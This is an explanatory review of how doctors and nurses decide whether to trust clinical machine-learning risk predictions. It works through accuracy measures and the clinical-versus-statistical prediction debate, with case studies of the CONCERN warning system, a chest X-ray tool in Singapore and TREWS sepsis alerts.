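# How clinicians decide whether to trust machine-learning predictions

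## Risk predictions and what it means to trust one

A clinical risk prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a given condition or outcome, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cardiac arrest or death within thirty days. Hospitals have used rough versions for decades, mostly early warning scores that add up points for an abnormal pulse, temperature or blood pressure. Machine-learning models learn from the records of past patients which measurements went with which outcomes, then apply the pattern to the current patient. The doctor or nurse who receives the prediction usually cannot redo the calculation but has to decide whether to act on it. Clinicians often decide by checking whether the prediction fits their own assessment of the patient.

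*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls a model diagnostic if it estimates the probability of something the patient already has, and prognostic if it estimates the probability of something to come. Its running example, ADNEX, is a diagnostic model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) uses a prognostic model as a case study. That model continuously recalculates the probability that a patient's heart will stop in the next ten minutes, using heart rate, breathing rate, pulse, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and the variation between heartbeats from the bedside monitor. Other models use laboratory results, scans or nurses' typed notes.

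A clinician may see a prediction as a percentage, a line that rises or falls over the day, a place in a ranked list, an alert that interrupts other work, or just a colour. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) studied a warning system that puts a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. Somebody has to choose the thresholds for colours and alerts. For ADNEX the usual threshold is 10%, above which the surgeon considers the more extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. The threshold for an alert therefore depends on a judgement about how serious each kind of mistake is, and whoever chose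 it may have knowingly accepted a fair number of false alarms.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 inpatients, of whom 30 will develop sepsis. The model flags 80% of the patients who will develop sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
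| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The model flags 24 of the 30 patients who develop sepsis and misses six. It also flags 97 of the 970 patients who don't. Of the 121 flagged patients, 24, or about one in five, develop sepsis. This share is called the positive predictive value.

Many people are surprised that only about one in five alerts is correct when the model's sensitivity and specificity are respectable. Sepsis is rare in this group, so false alarms among the many patients without it outnumber correct alerts among the few who have it. In a unit where 150 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the same model would flag 120 of them along with 85 others, and nearly three in five alerts would be correct. Even in the first group, an alert raises the probability of sepsis from 3% to about 20%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 0.7%.

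Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold, since a lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. To summarize performance in a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. The example contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 possible pairs of one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranked about 24,700 of them correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

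The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then get advice against the operation she needs. They also argue that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because the AUROC doesn't account for the consequences of the model's mistakes.

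The division by 100 destroys the model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 15% risk of death within thirty days. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients given that figure will die in that time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave each of the 1,000 inpatients a 3% risk of sepsis would match the overall frequency but not help clinicians choose whom to examine.

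All these figures describe performance in the patients on whom they were measured. External validation means testing a model on patients from a different place or time than those it was built on, and Alkan and colleagues note that studies with both internal and external validation remain fairly scarce. Some models still perform well when tested this way. ADNEX, which was built on 5,909 patients recruited up to 2012, reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women recruited from 2015 on. But *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data all change.

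### Trust, reliance and adoption

Following research on human-computer interaction, Schwartz and colleagues define trust as the extent to which a user is confident in a system's output and willing to act on it. At the bedside, the willingness to act matters most. Trust in this sense differs from reliance, which is what clinicians actually do with the output, whatever they say about trust.

Clinicians can rely on a prediction while having little trust in it. Harrigan and colleagues interviewed five clinicians who looked after critically ill heart patients at a children's hospital. The clinicians voiced little trust in statistical predictions, partly because a model lacks "clinical acumen". Yet four of the five described following the trend of the predictions, and one remarked that, however little you trusted the output, you would still check on the patient more often when the risk was rising.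 This is the clinicians' own account, and the researchers did not observe them at work. It also seems possible for a doctor to speak well of a tool but never open it.

Adoption depends on whether a hospital buys a tool, connects it to its records and keeps it running, and trust is only one influence on it. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 review of how such tools enter practice, includes a Dutch interview study by Strohm and colleagues of software that assesses bone maturity from X-rays of children's hands. Pressure to contain costs, a hospital-wide innovation strategy and a "local champion" helped adoption, while wide differences in trust between radiologists and the doctors who referred the children hindered it. A hospital can thus adopt a model that most of its staff ignore, so a count of how many doctors now use AI is weak evidence of how much they trust it.

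The goal is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the model is for the kind of case at hand. (This is unrelated to model calibration.) Trust can fail in two ways. A clinician may rely on wrong output, which psychologists call automation bias when the clinician does so despite evidence against it, or may reject correct output. In the sepsis example, a doctor who gave antibiotics after every alert would treat 97 patients unnecessarily, while a doctor who dismissed every alert would miss 24 who were about to become seriously ill. A doctor with calibrated trust in that model would examine the patient after each alert, expecting to find nothing four times out of five.

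The definition includes the phrase "for the kind of case at hand" because a model can be reliable on general wards and poor in patients just out of surgery. A doctor who trusts it equally in both places will be wrong in one of them. It is also hard to judge whether a single risk prediction was wrong. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient stays well, the model has made no mistake, because four in five such patients should stay well. Clinicians can check whether 20% was the right figure only by looking at outcomes across a group of patients, but they see patients one at a time.

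### Checking a model against one's own patients

In personal validation, a clinician judges a model by comparing its output with their own assessment of patients they know. Agreement between the two is called concordance, and disagreement is called discordance.

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, half of them still in training. Each considered a hypothetical tool that disagreed with the doctor. In intensive care, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the doctor had not suspected; in the emergency department, the tool gave a high urgency score to a patient who looked generally well. The clinicians said that familiar measures such as sensitivity and specificity mattered when a tool first arrived, but their continued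 use depended on whether it was "repeatedly successful in prognosticating their patient's condition" in their own experience. They would accept an imperfect model so long as they could see why it fell short, for instance because it had not taken some part of the patient's history into account.

Ten people's answers about imaginary alerts cannot establish how doctors behave, and the researchers had picked clinicians who already knew something about machine learning. But Harrigan and colleagues found something similar in interviews two years later. Their clinicians checked the model's output against their own reading of the patient. Three of the five called part of that reading a "gut feeling", which combined laboratory results, vital signs, and the patient's colour and sweating.

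The sepsis model gives an idea of how much a clinician can learn this way. If each alert has the same one-in-five chance of being right, a doctor who answers ten should expect two real cases, but has about a one-in-nine chance of seeing none and nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing three or more. Two doctors on the same ward could easily form opposite opinions of the model, each consistent with what they had seen.

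A diagnostic prediction can be checked because, after a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist can examine it and determine whether ADNEX was right. Forecasts are harder because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, clinicians are asked to believe them before there is any objective sign of the outcome. If a doctor examines a patient after an alert and finds nothing, the alert may be false, or it may have come before any signs appeared, which is the model's purpose.

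A patient's outcome does not settle whether a risk prediction was right, because the doctor may have treated the patient in the meantime. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high risk with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the forecast looks wrong. They warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may seem the least accurate once in use, and that clinicians may therefore lose trust in them.

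In the sepsis example, successful treatment would make the model look worse. Suppose doctors act on all 121 alerts and early treatment prevents sepsis in 12 of the 24 flagged patients who would have developed it. Only 12 alerts are now followed by sepsis, so the positive predictive value falls from one in five to one in ten. Measured sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 67%, because the model flagged 12 of the 18 patients who still develop sepsis.

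A prediction can also look correct because clinicians acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with failing lungs and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. Later versions of the model, trained on deaths like this one, put the chance at zero. A doctor who judged the model by its record would trust it more each year. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves more generally that a model can keep ranking patients well after a hospital starts using it, even while its use harms some of them. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because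 its introduction did not change what happens to patients.

### The older dispute over clinical judgement

Personal validation judges a prediction against the clinician's own impression, and psychologists have argued for seventy years about how reliable such impressions are. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing expert judgment with formulas that combine the same information by rule. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, on such things as parole, college grades and the results of electroshock treatment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them, including one study that Meehl had mistakenly scored for the clinicians. A larger review, *Clinical versus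 mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Of its 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly even and eight favoured the clinicians, although in most of those eight the clinicians had more information than the formula did.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's finding, that statistical rules generally predict at least as well as clinicians, is true almost by definition under three conditions: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the score is averaged over many cases. If a fraction q of patients with identical data have the outcome, and a forecast p is penalised by its squared distance from what happens, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast for everyone in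 the group is therefore the group's own rate, which statistical methods are designed to estimate. Meehl recognised that a clinician may know something the data leave out. For example, a table may give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but a clinician can see that he has a broken leg. Meehl replied that one should then count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception.

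If clinicians are on average the less accurate forecasters, personal validation is a problem, because a doctor who distrusts a model for disagreeing with him may be judging the better forecast by the worse one. However, Recht stresses that people can build statistical rules badly and that good ones become outdated, so a particular hospital's model may well be worse than its doctors. More importantly, the old studies compared the clinician's forecast with the formula's. They did not measure how well clinicians do when they see the model's output and look at the patient before deciding. Grove and Meehl dismissed the objection that clinicians "use both", because when an equation and an admissions committee disagree about a dental-school applicant, someone still has to admit or reject him. That is true, but that person's accuracy depends on which disagreements he or she resolves in the model's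 favour. A doctor who overrode the model only when it was wrong would do better than either alone, but one who overrode it whenever it was surprising could lose most of its benefit.

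## CONCERN: nurses and doctors check a warning score against their own impression

The system of green, yellow and red circles that Schwartz and colleagues studied is called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses. Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, leads the project with Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers have interviewed clinicians who used CONCERN on the wards and tested it in a large randomized trial, which is rare for a warning system of this kind. Personal validation is unusual with CONCERN because the model estimates a patient's risk from what nurses do when they are worried, so the circle a nurse compares with her own impression partly reflects her own concern.

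### From a nurse's worry to a coloured circle

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before routine measurements show it. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) attribute this to intuition in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as blood pressure that takes longer than before to recover after the nurse turns the patient in bed. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic asked nurses to rate their worry on a five-point scale during 3,551 hospital stays. According to *Study: Nurse concern reliably predicts deterioration*, a 2019 summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders, the ratings predicted deterioration better than most published early warning scores. Nurses with more than a year's experience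 were right 79% of the time, and newer ones 68%.

A nurse's worry about a patient is hard to pass on. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, point out that nurses struggle to justify it when the vital signs look unchanged. With paper charts, a nurse could flag a concern by slipping a coloured sheet into the front or circling a value in red. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, note that electronic records have no cue that stands out as well, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments in which nurses record their concerns.

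But a worried nurse also changes her routine, and the changes end up in the record. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), the supplement to the trial report, gives two examples. A nurse may measure a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires it every six. Or she may hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 instead of the usual 90 or so.

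CONCERN's model looks for changes like these. Every hour it processes the last 24 hours of a patient's record, using the wording and frequency of nurses' notes, how often vital signs are checked, how often nurses comment on those checks, and the administration of medicines. A blood pressure check at an unusual hour matters more than the reading itself. The developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019 to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours, which meant dying, having a cardiac arrest, developing sepsis, needing a rapid-response team or going to intensive care.

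In development, the model reached a high average AUROC of 0.95. Its average accuracy of 97% is nearly uninformative, because few patients deteriorate on any given day and a model that marked everyone green would also be right nearly all the time. Rossetti and her colleagues report that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning than other early warning systems.

Once a patient has been in hospital for 24 hours, the circle appears on the patient list, the first screen that nurses and doctors see after logging in. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, notes that displays like this avoid interrupting clinicians but make the information easier to miss. Clicking on the circle opens a second screen with the factors behind the colour, the nursing entries that contributed to each factor, a trend line, and the patient's position relative to others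 in the hospital.

### Seventeen interviews

Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and one physician assistant at two hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. CONCERN had been running there since the summer of 2020, and the interviewees had worked with it for between one and six months. The video interviews lasted 39 minutes on average. To avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, the researchers also invited clinicians who did not use CONCERN routinely. But the interviewees knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have softened their criticism. Fourteen of the 17 came from one hospital, and none worked in intensive care.

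The clinicians judged CONCERN's accuracy mainly by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. One nurse felt good about it because it "very much aligned with how the patient was progressing". The physician assistant said colleagues noticed the colours but didn't really talk about them, because the colours sometimes didn't match how a patient was doing. A nurse said she would trust the system less if a patient she was worried about had a green circle.

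Some clinicians treated the score as one piece of information among many and were not bothered when it disagreed with their own impression. One nurse sometimes wondered, after a whole day with a sick patient, why the circle wasn't red, but this was "not frequent enough for me to say, 'oh, this is garbage'", and she still looked at the colours at the start of each shift. A doctor recalled a yellow circle that was plainly wrong, because the nurses had been documenting a lot for reasons unrelated to deterioration, but was still glad of the prompt to check. Schwartz and colleagues infer that the more a clinician's decision rests on a score, the more agreement the clinician will demand. That seems right for a tool whose false alarms take only a minute of reading to check, and it implies that the tolerance found here would not carry over to a system that tells doctors to start a drug.

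None of the 17 clinicians asked for an accuracy figure until the interviewer brought it up, and then they said one would be helpful. The Toronto clinicians in the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues had wanted a certainty score beside each prediction, but they were thinking about hypothetical tools. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that clinicians with a real tool simply compare its scores with what they see in their patients. When asked how they would find out whether CONCERN was accurate, some of the 17 said they would want to understand it better. Many wanted to know which single value had turned a patient yellow, but the model cannot supply this because the colour depends on many features at once.

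They did want other kinds of evidence. One doctor would have been more inclined to use the score after a peer-reviewed study and wanted research on whether such a system was fair to all groups of patients. Another said that stories from colleagues who had caught a deteriorating patient in time "pull like a lot of weight".

Many also expected to rely on such a system more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. But a doctor on a night shift may have no impression of the patient to compare with the colour. Any trust in the score then has to come from the doctor's experience with other patients during the day, when the doctor needed the score less.

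### What ten alerts can show

Suppose a nurse accurately records whether each alert was right. If each alert has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, the probability that exactly k of n alerts are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k alerts from n. The table compares two tools whose alerts are right 20% and 40% of the time, a large difference in practice.

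| Correct alerts out of ten | Tool that is right 20% of the time | Tool that is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or fewer | 68% | 17% |
| Three | 20% | 21% |
| Four or more | 12% | 62% |

Over ten alerts, the worse tool has a 12% chance of getting four or more right, as one would expect of the better tool. The better tool has a 17% chance of getting two or fewer right. A nurse who counts exactly three correct alerts learns almost nothing about which tool is in use, because both are about equally likely to produce that result. If two nurses each check ten alerts from a different tool, there is a 22% chance that the worse tool will get at least as many right as the better one.

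A nurse could judge the tool much more reliably after 50 alerts. A nurse who called the tool good if at least 15 of the 50 were right would wrongly approve the worse tool about 6% of the time and wrongly reject the better one about 5% of the time. At one alert a week, though, 50 alerts would take about a year, and few people keep such a count in their heads.

Timing also makes it hard for nurses to learn whether a CONCERN warning was right. If the warning comes a day or two before the patient deteriorates, the nurse who saw the red circle may have gone home by then. Unless she looks the patient up later, she will remember a patient who seemed fine.

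The tally also leaves out the misses that nurses share with the model. A nurse notices a wrong green circle if she is already worried about the patient. If she isn't, the circle matches her own view, and she either counts it as agreement or doesn't think about it. Suppose a model misses six patients with sepsis and their nurses are worried about three of them. The nurses will count those three misses against the model but not the other three, which they missed too. They will also count a red circle beside a patient who seems well against the score, although that is the only situation in which they could learn something new from an alert. Judging a score by concordance therefore favors tools that repeat what clinicians already think.

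### The trial

Rossetti and colleagues ran the trial in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the northeastern United States and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It lasted a year at each system, between October 2020 and October 2022. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units, half to display the circles and half not to. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | Circles shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio |
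| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 |

The ratio for deaths means that, at any point in the stay, patients on units with the circles were dying at a rate about 36% lower than the others (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), after adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar differences. NEJM Journal Watch reports this as one fewer death for every 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues give the reduction in length of stay as 11.2%, but their averages and adjusted ratio both work out at about 9%. They interpret the extra moves to intensive care as a sign that staff acted earlier.

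The researchers counted each stay once, by whichever event came first, so in each group the four kinds of event in the table and the patients who went home alive add up to the number of stays. The 181 and 265 deaths therefore include only patients who died without first having sepsis, an arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Someone who moved to intensive care and died there a week later appears in the table as a move. Since the circles led to more moves, part of the drop in deaths could come from counting more deaths as moves.

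Columbia University's project page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, summarizes a later comparison of 1,013 hospital stays that included an unplanned move to intensive care. Patients from units with the circles died less often than those from the other units. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the circles also prompted staff to move patients who were less ill, the death rate would be lower even if the move helped nobody.

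The trial's other weaknesses are more ordinary. Patients often moved between units with and without the circles, so the researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. The group with the circles had nine intensive care units and the usual-care group had twelve, and usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and both health systems were urban. The trial is strong evidence that displaying the circles changed what staff did, and decent evidence that patients benefited. The size of the effect on deaths is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

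Logs of how often clinicians opened CONCERN's detailed screen don't show whether they trusted the score. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee, Cato and colleagues, 2025) measured use with these logs and found that clinicians opened the screen about equally often whatever the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or first language. But the coloured circle is visible without a click, so the logs can't distinguish a nurse who saw a red circle and went straight to the bedside from one who ignored it. They are a better measure of curiosity about the reasons for a colour than of reliance on it.

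### A score built from nurses' behaviour

When a nurse worries about a patient, she checks the patient more often, and the checks can turn the circle red. If she then takes the red circle as confirmation, she is counting her own worry twice. A sepsis model that uses doctors' orders as input can likewise reflect a suspicion the doctor already had. CONCERN only partly repeats the nurse's worry, because it covers 24 hours, including colleagues' work on earlier shifts, and weighs her behaviour by what such behaviour led to in past patients. A new nurse might learn something from seeing that her checks resemble those made before earlier emergencies.

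For doctors, the score is also a sign of how concerned the nurses are. One doctor liked CONCERN for that reason, having learned in training to "trust your nurses, if they're concerned, you're concerned". Rossetti, quoted in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, describes its purpose as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". The score can do this even if every nurse only checks it against her own impression, which may be why a tool that adds little to one nurse's knowledge could still help her patient.

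People can overestimate a patient's risk if they treat a nurse's worry and a warning score as independent evidence, because the score may reflect the extra checks a worried nurse makes. One nurse in the interviews imagined using a red circle to back up a request for treatment: "this is just evidence that we need to do intervention". Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of patients like hers deteriorate and that a nurse's worry multiplies the odds by four, which raises the risk to about 17%. A red circle would raise it further, to about 46%, if it were separate evidence of equal strength, but would leave it at 17% if it only reflected that nurse's extra checks. A doctor who hears from the nurse and then sees the circle can't easily tell which figure is closer to the truth.

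Schwartz and colleagues also found that several nurses had changed what they charted, or said they would, so that the score's colour matched their own view of the patient. One tried to include things she believed affected the score, and when the colour didn't change, she wondered whether she was using the wrong comment boxes. The researchers had designed CONCERN to add nothing to nurses' paperwork, and they note that nurses are used to simpler scores, such as one for the risk of falls, where they enter the points themselves.

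Charting of this kind weakens personal validation further, since a nurse who adjusts her entries until the colour agrees with her has produced that agreement herself. It may also weaken the model, which learned that extra entries precede emergencies from the records of nurses who were not thinking about a score. Entries made to change the colour could convey real concern more directly, or they could turn circles red across the ward. Rossetti explains in the supplement that the original trial plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case nurses' habits shifted. After an interim check at the first site, the team saw no need for one and kept the same version throughout. This is somewhat reassuring about the trial period, but a check on overall performance could miss a habit confined to a few wards.

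Nurses' habits also differ between hospitals. One interviewee doubted that the frequency of notes meant anything, because she wrote one at the end of every shift regardless. Columbia University's page reports that a team including Rossetti and Cato reproduced the approach on records from 208 American hospitals, which suggests that it does not depend on the customs of two health systems. It also reports that in a rural hospital the score agreed with expert chart review for 97% of 265 patients. This figure again measures agreement, but with experts instead of ward nurses. The experts were reading charts that nurses had written, and high agreement is easy to reach when most patients are stable.

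### Family doctors and chest X-rays in Singapore

Clinicians have a better chance to check a diagnostic tool than a warning score. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 of the 31 eligible doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, 10 individually and 10 in two focus groups. In January 2025, the clinic had introduced Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. If the software found an X-ray normal, the doctor could read it and send the patient home before a radiologist reported on it. If it found an abnormality, the X-ray moved up the queue for a same-day radiologist's report. Radiologists still reported on every X-ray.

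These doctors, too, gained confidence when the output matched their own reading. One called the software largely credible because it "correlates with what we expect". But unlike the users of CONCERN, some asked for sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard behind them, and one wanted the software to meet the same standards as any other investigation. A briefing on its sensitivity had reassured another. The difference probably comes from habit, since doctors learn early to think of an X-ray as a test with a known error rate, and a nurse's worry has no published sensitivity.

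The doctors could also compare the software with the radiologist's report, which arrived within a day. If the software passed an X-ray as normal and the radiologist found a shadow on the lung, the clinic could recall the patient, and the miss came to light even if the doctor had not been worried. This avoids the main weakness of checking a score against one's own impression, but each doctor still had only a small sample to judge from. The software processed 587 X-rays in the ten weeks from early May to mid-July 2025 and flagged 410, which is about 13 flags for each of the 31 doctors if they shared them evenly.

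Several doctors complained that the software flagged too many X-rays, and in use it did flag 70% of them. The clinic had deliberately lowered the threshold to miss fewer cases, which gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in local validation. At those rates, the software would flag about 61% of X-rays if half were abnormal. Either well over half of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal or the software was raising more false alarms than it had in validation. Doctors can't tell which from their impressions alone, but comparing all 410 flags with the radiologists' reports could show it.

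The software was most useful to doctors who were already confident at reading X-rays, because they were willing to act before the radiologist's report came. Less confident doctors had more to gain from a second opinion, but they could not tell when to believe the software and waited for the radiologist. CONCERN's users, by contrast, expected to rely on its score more on night shifts, because they knew the patients less well. The difference may be due to the stakes, since a doctor who follows a red circle from CONCERN goes to look at the patient, while one who accepts the software's "normal" reading of an X-ray sends the patient home and may have to answer for it. One doctor thought it unfair that, without the radiologists, all of the responsibility would fall on the family doctor.

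## TREWS: sepsis alerts that doctors could confirm at the bedside

When a doctor opens a TREWS sepsis alert at Johns Hopkins, a university health system based in Baltimore, they enter whether the patient has sepsis, and the hospital keeps the answer. These answers are better evidence of trust than clicks on CONCERN's detailed screen, which are poor evidence that a nurse believed the colour. Over two years, 1,965 clinicians at five hospitals answered alerts on more than 28,000 hospital visits, usually with the patient close enough to examine.

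In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The kidneys may fail, blood pressure may drop, and the patient may become confused. Studies have linked each hour's delay in treatment to more deaths, so doctors want to start antibiotics early. But fever and a fast pulse have many other causes, and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Researchers disagree about how to identify the patients who had sepsis, even when they can review the full record afterwards.

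### From risk score to a doctor's answer

Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, and her colleagues developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from the records of past patients. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from laboratory results, vital signs, notes, earlier illnesses, procedures and medicines. The developers left antibiotics out of the medicines, presumably because a prescription would show that a doctor already suspected an infection. They set each hospital's alert threshold at the level that would have caught 80% of the sepsis cases in its past records.

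When a patient's risk crosses the threshold, an icon appears beside the patient's name. No window pops up, and the doctor can carry on without responding. Clicking the icon opens a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the measurements behind the alert, and the state of the patient's treatment. There the doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants who can diagnose sepsis can do the same. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on if the patient seems confused or shows signs of a new infection.

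Stars on the page mark the measurements that most affected the predicted risk. To choose them, the software replaces each value with the average for all patients and checks how much the risk changes. For example, a patient's high temperature gets a star if replacing it with the average would sharply lower the predicted risk.

### Two years at five hospitals

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 emergency visits and admissions and raised an alert on 31,591 of them, about one in fifteen. Doctors entered an answer for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for most other alert systems. Doctors confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they answered.

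The researchers identified sepsis cases afterwards by searching the records for evidence of a suspected infection, such as doctors' orders, within 48 hours of signs of organ damage. They allowed for long-term illnesses that can look like sepsis. By these criteria, 9,805 visits involved sepsis, and TREWS had flagged 82% of them. The table below rearranges the published counts.

| | Visits | Sepsis by the researchers' criteria | Share |
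| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert, doctor confirmed | 10,644 | 5,388 | 51% |
| Alert, doctor dismissed | 17,599 | 2,215 | 13% |
| Alert, no answer | 3,348 | 430 | 13% |
| No alert | 437,828 | 1,772 | 0.4% |

The alert alone raised the probability of sepsis from 2% to about 25%. The doctor's answer then divided the flagged patients into a group where half had sepsis and a group where one in eight did. Clinicians had competed with the formula in the old contests, but here they saw its output first and clearly added information to it.

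The table probably makes them look better than they are, though. The researchers' criteria rely partly on doctors' own orders, so a doctor who confirms an alert and then orders tests for infection makes the patient more likely to count as a case. For the same reason, a patient whose infection nobody suspected may not count at all, and the 82% leaves out sepsis that both the model and the staff missed. On the other hand, some of the 2,215 dismissals may have been right at the time, if the patient developed sepsis later in the stay.

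Henry and colleagues describe the alert's precision by the share of alerts that doctors confirmed, more than one in three. That figure measures how often doctors agreed with the alert. By the researchers' own criteria for sepsis, the alert was right about one time in four, and half of the patients whom doctors confirmed did not meet those criteria. Some doctors may have confirmed alerts as a precaution, and the criteria may have missed some real cases. The counts don't show how much each of these contributed to the difference.

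To see what made doctors respond, the researchers studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. Doctors answered 80% of these alerts within three hours. Those who had answered another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days were 22% more likely to answer in that time than those who had not, after adjustment for the other factors studied. Emergency doctors were also 22% more likely to answer in time than doctors on the wards. The patient's condition made almost no difference, though doctors were slightly more likely to answer promptly for patients over 70. After a day with many alerts on a unit, doctors were 6% less likely to respond in time.

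Henry and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the effect of recent experience. Using the tool may build trust in it, or doctors who recently answered an alert may already have been more inclined to answer alerts. A hospital could test this by giving randomly chosen doctors practice with the tool and comparing their later responses with those of other doctors.

### Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths

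In the same 3,775 patients, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than when the doctor dismissed it or did not answer in time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that in a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis by Roy Adams and others, death was 3.3 percentage points less common when a doctor had confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These reductions imply about 14 deaths per 100 patients with timely confirmation and about 18 without it.

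The review warns that other differences between the patients may explain part of this, because nobody randomized how the clinicians responded. The problem is worse for the antibiotic figure. Doctors who confirm an alert think the patient has sepsis and would order antibiotics with or without a computer prompt, while doctors who dismiss it think otherwise and wait. The gap in timing would therefore appear even if TREWS had influenced nobody. Comparing alerts that doctors answered within three hours, whatever the answer, with those they didn't avoids sorting patients by what the doctor believed, and gives a smaller gap of 1.12 hours. Even then, the doctors who answered promptly may have had more time that day.

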